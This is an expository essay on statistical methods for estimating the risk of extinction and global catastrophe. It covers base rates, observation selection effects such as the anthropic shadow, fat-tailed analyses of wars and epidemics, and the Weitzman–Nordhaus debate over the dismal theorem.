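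Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 83 (1.2 per cent) chance of nuclear war in the next year, and a 55 per cent chance of at least one in the next century (1 − 82/182). A constant annual risk of 1.2 per cent would give 70 per cent over the century. Laplace's rule gives less because each year without nuclear war would lower the estimate for the following year.

The 55 per cent is not a reliable forecast, because it assumes a uniform prior. Under that prior, someone in 1945 would have thought a yearly risk above 50 per cent as likely as one below it, and few people believe that about any kind of war. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which puts more weight on probabilities close to 0 and 1. With that prior, the same 81 years give a 33 per cent chance over the next century. The 22-point difference comes entirely from the assumption about what was plausible before the record began.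 For natural extinction, the same switch lowers the chance over the next century from about 0.05 to 0.025 per cent, and it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on which is right.

### The natural extinction rate

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of time that humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Survival time reflects every natural hazard, including any that scientists haven't discovered, while adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other listed hazards could miss some.

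"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" assumes a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*), the continuous version of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It compares each possible rate with a negligible one of 1 in 100 million. Surviving 200,000 years would be about a tenth as likely at a rate of 1 in 87,000 as at the negligible rate, and about a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000. The paper therefore concludes with modest confidence that the natural rate is below 1 in 87,000, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. The rule of three, which uses a likelihood of one in twenty, gives a bound between the two.

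The bound also depends on when the record starts:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Rate that makes survival a tenth as likely | Rate that makes it a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
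| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Using the record of the whole genus instead of our species alone tightens the bound tenfold. Whether this is legitimate depends on how similar the dangers *Homo erectus* faced were to those people face today. Several other human species died out, and our ancestors probably helped cause some of those extinctions.

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues checked the result against other kinds of evidence. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Palaeontologists have counted 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million. All of these imply yearly rates well below the bound.

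One recent estimate is that a volcanic eruption throwing out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens every 17,000 years. Such eruptions would be an exception to the once-in-87,000-years figure only if more than about one in five of them would kill everyone. Some researchers think the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, nearly ended the human species. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. Flood basalts, far larger outpourings of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions, happen only once every 20 to 30 million years.

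### Asteroids can be counted

Asteroid impacts are a natural risk too, but researchers can estimate their rate from more than the fact that humanity has survived. Small impacts are common, and large ones leave craters that geologists can measure and often date, so researchers can count events and check the rate for large bodies against the rate for smaller ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 kilometre across and one every 6 million years for those at least 5 kilometres across. These rates imply chances of about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 60,000 per century. An impact that raised enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis worldwide would happen about once in 15 million years.

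Astronomers can also look at the asteroids themselves. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that searches of the sky had become more important than craters for estimating the danger. Once astronomers have found an asteroid and worked out its orbit, they can predict whether it will hit the Earth in the coming decades without relying on an average impact rate.

An extinction-level asteroid impact is unprecedented in human history, but researchers can still estimate a usable base rate from smaller impacts, impacts that happened before humans existed, and asteroids that have not hit Earth. This makes it close to the kind of risk that engineers handle with return periods. For nuclear war, the comparable evidence is a few close calls, and there is none for a technology that nobody has built.

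### Which past cases count

The bound on natural extinction applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over the period it covers, so it leaves out hydrogen bombs and other new technologies.

Some dangers are partly natural. Air travel can spread a natural disease much further than it once would have spread, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound is still somewhat useful in such cases. Suppose someone claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Since the old rate was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, they have to explain how modern conditions multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by at least 870 if we use the 1-in-870,000 bound.

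Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the risks from human activity are probably greater than the natural ones, but admit this conclusion is much more speculative. Their main illustration is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the 1-in-14,000 bound. Both inputs are guesses, and 1962 may well have been the most dangerous year of the nuclear age, so the comparison doesn't show the risk in an average year. Still, the natural bound is so low that even a small man-made risk can exceed it.

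Every base rate depends on the choice of reference class, and for new dangers several classes are usually defensible. One can count the record of nuclear war in years from 1945, which gives 81. Someone who thinks that nuclear war requires two nuclear powers would start in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and get a bound of 3.9 per cent a year. Someone who thinks that wars arise from crises would count crises instead, and if there have been ten serious ones without a nuclear war, the 95 per cent bound is about 26 per cent per crisis. The base rate also depends on how the event is defined. The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in 1945, so only an all-out nuclear exchange is unprecedented. One can also include nuclear war in the much larger class of great wars and use the distributions that researchers have fitted to past wars, as others have done for pandemics.

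There is no formula for choosing which past cases to use when estimating a risk. A narrow class contains cases that resemble the danger, but too few of them, while a broad class contains many that may be irrelevant. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Insurers face it too, since the same house can be a brick house, an old house and a house by a river. But they can try several classes and see which best predicts next year's fires, whereas researchers can't test their choice against human extinctions because none has happened.

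Sceptics use past predictions of the end of the world as their reference class. People have made such predictions since antiquity, and every one that has come due has failed. If a hundred have failed, the chance that the next one is right is below 3 per cent by the rule of three and about 1 per cent by Laplace's rule. Sceptics ask why anyone should treat the latest warnings differently.

This is a good argument against anyone who says the end is certain or names a date. It is weaker against someone who claims a small probability, because a warning of a 1 per cent chance isn't proved wrong when nothing happens. If people issued a hundred independent 1 per cent warnings and every estimate was exactly right, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that none of the catastrophes happened. With a hundred 10 per cent warnings, that chance would be about 3 in 100,000. So a long list of comparable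 10 per cent warnings, with no catastrophe among them, would be a strong reason for researchers to lower their estimates.

The disagreement is about which past predictions are comparable. A scriptural prophecy has little in common with a physicist's calculation of what a bomb will do, and most of the technologies that worry researchers are less than a century old, so it is hard to find a hundred similar warnings about them. Some predictions also fail because people act on them, as governments did when they restricted the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. But researchers who set the old prophecies aside should be able to explain why their own reasons are better, because many failed prophets also believed that this time the mechanism was real.

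### Histories that nobody could observe

Any list of past predictions of human extinction can contain only failures, because no one would be alive to read it if one had come true. The same is true of every record in this section. If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to compile a shorter record.

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only survivors can observe it. Bostrom has compared it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. A catch made up only of fish longer than six inches is no reason to think the pond has no smaller ones, because the net could not have caught them.

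*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gives a false sense of security about how rare planet-destroying events are. Even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a place that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that would not be affected by the Earth's survival.

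The other planets provide enough evidence to judge some dangers. Physicists have speculated about exotic particles or tiny black holes that could consume a planet. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has been consumed in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers would notice if one had, because its gravity would still pull on the others. The survival of stars more than 10 billion years old is further evidence that such events are rare.

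The risk of vacuum decay is harder to estimate. In this hypothetical disaster, empty space itself changes to a state of lower energy, and the change spreads outward at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming or observe that it had destroyed somewhere else, so the survival of the other planets doesn't show that it is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the time when the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, few regions would last long enough for late-forming planets to produce observers, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters are not frequent.

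Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* and multiplied it by e^(−*t*/τ), the chance that a region survives that long if disasters come every τ years on average. This gives the distribution of formation dates that observers should expect to find. The calculation doesn't depend on how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that time only contributes a separate factor, which cancels. If τ were below 2.5 billion years, observers would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding that their planet formed as late as the Earth did. If it were below 1.1 billion, the chance would be less than 0.1 per cent. They concluded, at 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes strike less than once in a billion years.

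The bound covers only natural disasters that permanently sterilise a planet. It has some use in safety reports on particle colliders, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions. However, Tegmark and Bostrom said that it does not cover nuclear war or engineered microbes.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković tried to measure how badly this effect distorts ordinary estimates of risk. His model has a single possible catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption in the past million years, which happens with probability *P*. If it happens, humanity survives with probability *Q*.

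Take *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets. The eruption happens on 500 of them and kills everyone on 450. That leaves 550 planets with inhabitants, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who used that frequency as their estimate would think that the chance of an eruption was about 9 per cent, when it is really 50. Ćirković defined an "overconfidence parameter", the true probability divided by the frequency among survivors:

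η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*

With these numbers it is 5.5. It grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. If nobody can survive a type of event, no observer will find one in their past, however common such events are.

Three years later Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the region of unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow". Severe catastrophes are more likely to lie in the shadow, and so are recent ones, because life has had less time to recover from them. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the past million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. In their view, the absence of such a crater is no evidence that asteroids of that size are rare.

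They thought the effect would bias estimates for any poorly understood hazard that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and that scientists measure mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description best. Asteroids fit it less well, because astronomers can search the sky for them and the Moon also keeps a record of impacts. The Moon's record is of limited help, though, since scientists can't yet date most of its craters precisely and many of the large ones date from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago. Astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by observing other galaxies, and how often other stars pass close to the Sun by surveying its neighbourhood.

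Early humans could not date fossils or calculate extinction rates, so perhaps a species must survive for a long time before any of its members can ask how likely extinction is. Those who ask would then always find a long record of survival, however high the risk had been, which would cast doubt on the reassuring bound on natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this possibility.

They modelled several ways in which humans might have become "observers". In the simplest, it happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if that rate is extremely low, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two. To see why, suppose that a species typically needs a million years to produce observers and typically dies out after a thousand. The few that succeed do so after about a thousand years on average, so their records are short. A record of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence against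 such a high rate of extinction.

The bias becomes severe only if observers can't appear early. In the extreme case, becoming an observer takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, and the record contains almost no information about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this implausible, because biology and culture always involve some chance. They also noted that modern human behaviour, such as symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, but people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago. If some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the time needed to become an observer can't have been tightly fixed.

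### Can survivors take their record at face value?

In the philosophy working paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that none of these corrections is needed. In his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter that they could not have had different evidence.

He begins with the fishing net, whose catch is uninformative only if the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. If the person fishing knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net couldn't have caught any. Likewise, survivors know both how many disasters are in their record and that they survived, which is more likely if disasters are rare.

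A numerical example shows how the two considerations cancel. Suppose the past is divided into eleven periods and each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone on its planet. On 100,000 dangerous planets the chance of an eruption is one half in each period, and on 100,000 milder ones it is one in eleven. After eleven periods, only about 139 of the dangerous planets still have inhabitants. Their records typically show one eruption, just as if they lived on a milder planet, which is the bias that Ćirković described. But about 39,100 of the milder planets still have inhabitants. Roughly 54 dangerous planets and 3,855 milder ones have both inhabitants and a record of exactly one eruption. The odds that someone with that record lives on a milder planet are therefore about 72 to 1, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

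The factor of 5.5 measures how far the past frequency will probably fall below the true chance when that chance is already known. People estimating risk start from the frequency and have to infer the chance. Thomas compares the mistake of using the factor for that inference to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* leads to the same conclusion. In that model, a disaster happens with probability α in each of *N* periods, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that observers survive and find *k* disasters in their past is proportional to α^*k*(1 − α)^(*N*−*k*) × (1 − β)^*k*. The part with α is the same as for *k* heads in *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. With the uniform prior that Ćirković and colleagues use, the estimate of α therefore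 does not depend on how lethal the disasters are.

To test whether the survivors' own position makes a difference, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, a Martian who studies it from safety. Only Jill would still exist if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth. They have the same geological data, and Thomas argues that they should reach the same conclusion. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

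He then applies this to the earlier papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated the existence of observers as background knowledge and asked only what the length of the record added to it. But if observers take 200,000 years to appear, their existence is evidence that extinction is rare. When all the evidence is included, even the fixed-time model yields the original bounds. For vacuum decay, the universe's age of 13.7 billion years is enough to give a bound of one event per 4.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence. That is stricter than the bound of one per 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained at the same confidence level with a more complicated method.

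*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on an online forum, argues for a similar view with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. Someone who thinks survival is uninformative, because a dead player couldn't have observed anything, has no reason to keep the same gun. But players who keep it survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in a thousand. Jonas Moss, a commenter who had defended the idea that a survivor learns nothing, withdrew his argument after this exchange.

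The anthropic shadow can still arise under special assumptions. Suppose the universe has so many planets that some will have survivors whatever the true risk is, and that the risk is the same on all of them. Suppose also that people should reason as if they were a random sample from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. Their own existence is then no evidence that the risk is low, and the bias remains. The post objects that this choice of observers is arbitrary and hard to define outside a toy model. It is another case of the reference-class problem, since the group could be everyone who lives 4.5 billion years after their planet formed or everyone who lives 100,000 years after language began.

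A different choice of reference class leads to the doomsday argument. Someone who reasons as a random sample from all the humans who will ever live should find it much less surprising to be among the first 100 billion or so if there will be few humans in total, and so should conclude that extinction is probably closer than it seems. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of this argument and concludes that the yearly risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent. Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because it works only for people who choose that very inclusive class. Thomas accepts that his own position depends on a contested choice about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, but he thinks ordinary reasoning about coins and volcanoes shouldn't require a theory of who one might have been.

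In practice, the question is whether the years since 1945 count as evidence about nuclear war. The blog post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* considers a simplified Cold War. It assumes an even chance that human nature and politics make such a conflict either 99 per cent or 10 per cent likely to end in extinction. Of 1,000 worlds that go through the conflict, 500 are of the riskier type, of which 5 survive, and 500 are of the safer type, of which 450 survive. Survivors should therefore put the probability that their world is of the riskier type at 5/455, or 1.1 per cent. The two best-known theories of how to reason about one's own existence agree on this result. A commenter objected that, under one of the theories, survivors could not update their estimate if there were many planets and people compared themselves only with observers who lived after the invention of nuclear weapons.

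Survivors learn a great deal in this example because the two possible risks are so far apart. If the possible risks of extinction had been 10 per cent and 1 per cent, surviving the Cold War would have lowered the probability that the higher figure was correct only from 50 to 48 per cent.

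## Fat tails and events larger than any on record

The rule of three and Laplace's rule classify each past year only by whether an event happened. But wars and epidemics vary in size, and a record with no extinction may include hundreds of smaller disasters. If their sizes follow a regular pattern, analysts can use them to estimate how often something larger than anything on record would happen, much as hydrologists estimate the 100-year flood mostly from smaller floods. How well this works depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger.

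### Thin and fat tails

The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 2.72 metres, about one and a half times the average. If he joined 1,000 men of ordinary height, their average would rise by about a millimetre. Height has a thin tail, which means the probability of exceeding a given size falls exponentially or faster as the size grows. With a fat tail, the probability falls more slowly, and a single event can outweigh all the others combined.

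The standard fat-tailed distribution is the power law:

P(X > x) = (x/x₀)^(−α)

Here x₀ is the smallest event the formula covers, and α (alpha) is the tail index, which sets how fast the probability falls. A smaller α means a fatter tail.

Suppose the smallest possible loss is £1 million. If α is 3, a loss ten times larger is 1,000 (10³) times rarer, so one loss in 1,000 exceeds £10 million and one in a million exceeds £100 million. If α is 1.1, a loss ten times larger is only 12.6 times rarer, so one loss in 13 exceeds £10 million, one in 158 exceeds £100 million, and one in 2,000 exceeds £1 billion.

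Losses can be divided into bands of £1 million to £10 million, £10 million to £100 million, and so on, with losses in each band ten times larger than those in the band below. When α is 3, they are 1,000 times rarer, so each band adds 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, as much to the expected loss as the band below. When α is 1.1, they are 12.6 times rarer, so each band adds 10/12.6, or 79 per cent, as much. If α is 1 or less, each band adds at least as much as the one below it, and the expected loss is infinite unless something limits the size of events.

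This is why the average of past losses can mislead. Half of all records of 100 losses with an α of 1.1 contain nothing above about £92 million. The true average is £11 million, but losses below £92 million contribute only £4 million of it. The recorded average is therefore much too low in most records and much too high in the few that contain an enormous loss.

| Tail index α | How many times rarer an event ten times larger is | What each tenfold band adds, compared with the band below | Share of expected loss from events above the typical largest in 100 |
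|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 32% | 19% |
| 1.1 | 12.6 | 79% | 64% |

### Extreme value theory

Statisticians use extreme value theory to estimate the tail from a record of past events. They first choose a threshold and set aside the events below it, because small events are a poor guide to the largest ones, as border skirmishes are to world wars. To choose the threshold, they often plot the average amount by which events above each candidate threshold exceed it. As the threshold rises, this average stays constant if the tail is exponential and increases linearly if the tail is a power law, so they look for the point where the plot becomes straight.

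They then fit a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which the remaining events exceed the threshold. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an excess is larger than *w* is

(1 + ξ*w*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets the scale, and ξ (xi) sets the fatness of the tail. For a fat tail, ξ equals 1/α. Mathematicians have proved that for a wide class of distributions, the excesses follow this formula more and more closely as the threshold rises, so an analyst can study the tail without knowing the shape of the rest of the distribution.

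The last step is to extrapolate to much larger events, including sizes that nobody has seen. The analyst multiplies the share of events above the threshold by the formula's probability that such an event reaches the larger size. The theorem does not determine how high the threshold must be, and a higher one leaves fewer events to fit.

### Two thousand years of wars

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied this method to 565 armed conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to the war against Islamic State. They set the threshold at 25,000 deaths, which left 331 conflicts, and estimated ξ at 1.50, equivalent to a tail index of 0.67. On this curve, a war ten times deadlier is less than five times rarer. About 3 per cent of wars above the threshold would kill more than 10 million people,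 0.7 per cent more than 100 million and 0.15 per cent more than a billion.

A tail index below 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale before fitting the curve:

φ(*y*) = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*))

*L* is the threshold and *H* is the world population, taken as 7.2 billion. The formula hardly changes the toll of a war with 100 million deaths, which becomes 100.7 million. But 3.6 billion deaths become 5 billion, 7.1 billion become about 31 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinite. The researchers fitted the curve on this scale, which has no upper limit, and then converted the result back into deaths, which made the average finite.

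This calculation also scales the death tolls of past wars up to the present population. The wars of the Three Kingdoms in China killed an estimated 38 million people, nearly 19 per cent of humanity at the time and the largest share of any conflict in the data, so they count as about 1.35 billion deaths today. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths, about half the estimated true average of 36.9 million. More than half of that estimate comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record.

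The data also bear on the claim that war has declined since 1945. In the unscaled data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. Several decades without such a conflict would therefore be common even if the risk of war had not changed. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the record neither supports nor refutes a lasting decline.

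### Two and a half thousand years of epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, repeated the exercise for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed more than 1,000 people each. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths, accounts for nearly two-fifths of the total.

They set the threshold at 200,000 deaths, a toll that about 25 epidemics exceed, and estimated ξ at 1.62, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.62. Using the same correction for world population, they estimated that epidemics above the threshold kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the record. For epidemics of all sizes, they estimated an average of 7 million deaths, compared with 4.9 million in the record.

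They therefore concluded that it is a mistake in policy to compare deaths from a new disease with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, as many commentators did early in 2020. Deaths from ladder falls have a thin tail, so next year's total will be close to this year's, but an epidemic that has killed few people so far can still kill millions. The paper, published in April 2020, recorded COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, below its own threshold. The disease has since killed many millions.

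### Doubts about the data and the curve

Nobody counted the dead in most of these events. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million deaths, and the usual figure is 13 million. Historians long relied on tax censuses, whose totals may have fallen partly because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people. Historians also group campaigns that lasted for generations under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which turns many smaller wars into a single huge one. Wars in the Americas before Columbus are missing altogether.

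Cirillo and Taleb tested how much these problems matter. They drew 100,000 new samples from their list of wars, and the estimate of ξ fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5 per cent of them. Using the lower or higher death tolls also barely changed the estimate. So random errors and gaps in the list probably don't explain the fat tail. A shared bias could still distort it, for instance if chroniclers exaggerated the largest disasters more than the small ones, because the new samples would contain the same bias.

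The evidence on epidemics is weaker. Some death tolls come from Wikipedia and other popular websites. One test varied each toll by up to 20 per cent, but estimates for the 1918 influenza in the same table range from 17 to 100 million. With only about 25 events above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is 0.52, so a tail index from about 0.4 to 1.7 would fit the data reasonably well. Cirillo and Taleb accept that more data could bring ξ below 1, but expect epidemics to remain extremely erratic even then.

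The extrapolation is harder to defend. In the scaled record, wars with at least 50 million deaths begin about once in 104 years. Extending the fitted curve implies that a war that kills half of humanity should come about once in 1,900 years, which is a 5 per cent chance per century. No war has come close to that, and for most of the period no army could have reached half of humanity. The curve covers wars of that size only because the formula can be extended to them. Wars may well have some natural limit below the whole population, for example because armies run out of food or one side surrenders, and the record cannot show where that limit is if no war has reached it.

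A fitted tail also assumes that future events will resemble past ones. Cirillo and Taleb's average describes the next war only if it comes from the same mixture of causes as the wars on their list. The only nuclear weapons used in those wars were the two bombs dropped on Japan. A large nuclear exchange could kill in days as many people as the Three Kingdoms wars killed in decades, so the fitted tail may underestimate the chance of such a deadly war. For other hazards, a tail fitted to past events may overestimate the danger. The Black Death killed about a third of humanity when nobody knew what caused plague, but doctors can now treat it with antibiotics.

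The fitted curves are most useful for correcting the assumption that the largest event on record is the largest possible, which was roughly the mistake at Fukushima. They are much less informative about a hazard with a new cause. Cirillo and Taleb argue that planners should never base precautions on epidemiological models, because a model's average outcome hides the tail. That is a good reason not to plan for the average outcome, but when a pathogen is unlike any in the list, a model of how it spreads may be one of the few sources of information available.

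### The dismal theorem

Ignorance about a process can also produce fat tails, even when the process itself is not fat-tailed. Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result the "dismal theorem".

The theorem compares consumption today with consumption about two centuries from now. Consumption here means everything that contributes to people's standard of living, minus the damage from climate change. Suppose consumption growth follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a thin tail. If economists know the curve's spread, they can calculate the expected harm from bad outcomes, and it is finite.

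Analysts don't know the true spread of outcomes and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. The true spread might be much larger than the estimate, which would make terrible outcomes far more likely than they seem. To allow for this, analysts average over all possible spreads, weighting each by the evidence for it. In the standard case, this replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. With ten observations, an outcome five standard deviations below the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million on the normal curve and about 1 in 2,700 on the Student-t curve. The tail gets thinner with more observations but stays fat for any finite number of them.

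The next ingredient is marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption. A meal is worth more to a starving person than to a rich one. A common formula for marginal utility is *C*^(−η), where *C* is consumption and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone whose consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level values an extra unit 100 times as much, and a fall to a hundredth makes it 10,000 times as much. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit.

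The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption depends on the probability of each outcome multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption in that outcome. The table below shows these products as relative weights, so only the ratios between them matter. It assumes an η of 2 and a tail in which the probability density is inversely proportional to the tenth power of the drop in the logarithm of consumption.

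| Consumption, compared with today | Relative probability density | Marginal utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 14% | 0.001 | 55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7% | 1 in 10 million | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| 0.005% | 1 in 10 billion | 490 million | 0.05 |
| Two billionths | 1 in 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 23,000 |

As outcomes get worse, their probability at first falls faster than marginal utility rises, so each worse outcome adds less to expected marginal utility. Beyond a certain point, marginal utility rises faster than probability falls, and this continues without limit. Expected marginal utility, summed over all outcomes, is therefore infinite. If η is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is infinite too.

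More evidence moves the turning point further out but never removes it. In this example it lies at about 0.7 per cent of today's consumption. If the tail fell as the hundredth power, it would lie at about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's consumption. Nobody could live on that, so the infinity comes from outcomes in which no one would be left to value an extra unit of consumption.

Weitzman recognised that the model needed a lower limit on consumption and set it at the level where people die. He calculated it from λ (lambda), which measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the chance of its own destruction. λ resembles the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on road safety. If η is 2, the limit is about 1 per cent of today's consumption when λ is 100 and about 0.1 per cent when λ is 1,000. Weitzman proved that, for any finite amount of evidence,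 expected marginal utility grows without bound as λ does.

Weitzman thought climate change was the most important real case. One measure of the danger is "climate sensitivity", the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Weitzman combined 22 published studies, added an allowance for methane and carbon dioxide that warming soils might release, and estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude, but argued that economists who leave such outcomes out must explain why they don't matter.

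### Nordhaus and the ten-trillion-dollar asteroid

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of climate policy, thought the theorem rested on very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that society could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay however small the chance of the asteroid, even if it is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies don't behave like that, and Nordhaus saw no reason why they should. Infinite harm caused the same difficulty in the ruin argument. Nordhaus proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

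He also pointed out that a fat tail produces an infinite expected loss only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. To see how fat the tail is in practice, he looked at ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of these periods and by more than half in about 1 per cent. He estimated a tail index of about 4 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent.

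Nordhaus concluded that the tail was not fat enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. With a tail index of 3, he wrote, η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. That threshold seems to be too high by one, because it uses the exponent of the probability density instead of the tail index he had estimated. With the index, η has to be at least 3. His conclusion still holds for an η of 2, but only narrowly if the index is 2.4. The most extreme falls in his data also come from one country, Liberia, which could still trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world. A collapse of the whole world economy would have a different cause and no outside help.

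Nordhaus looked for a physical limit on climate sensitivity. An ice core from Antarctica shows that temperature and carbon dioxide have risen and fallen together over the past 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a simple comparison of the two exaggerates the effect of the gas on temperature and can serve as an upper bound. He got about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide and suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C, which would remove the infinity.

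His last point is that the theorem includes a loss but no policies for reducing it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would increase the expected loss without changing what people should do.

### Which possibilities belong in the analysis

Weitzman answered an early version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and returned to it in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a catastrophe. In the 2011 paper, he called infinity a "side show" and wrote that the real problem was that the answer depends heavily on assumptions nobody can check.

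His own model shows what he meant. If η is 2 and a catastrophe has probability *p*, the share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it is λ*p*/(1 + λ*p*), which gives these figures:

| Probability of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

None of these values of λ leads to the absurd conclusion about the asteroid. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance justifies spending almost nothing, so no special rule for ignoring tiny probabilities is needed. But at 1 in 10,000, the justified spending ranges from 1 per cent of everything people consume to half of it, depending on λ, and economists cannot determine by experiment what civilisation is worth.

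Weitzman drew two curves for climate sensitivity, one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed, and gave both a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 1.4 per cent on the fat-tailed curve and less than one in a million on the thin-tailed one. Observations near the middle of the range cannot show which curve is right, so the probability of extreme values is very uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its likely range, from 2–4.5°C in 2007 to 2.5–4°C in 2021. Very high values now look less probable than they did to Weitzman, but the shape of the far tail is still a matter of judgement.

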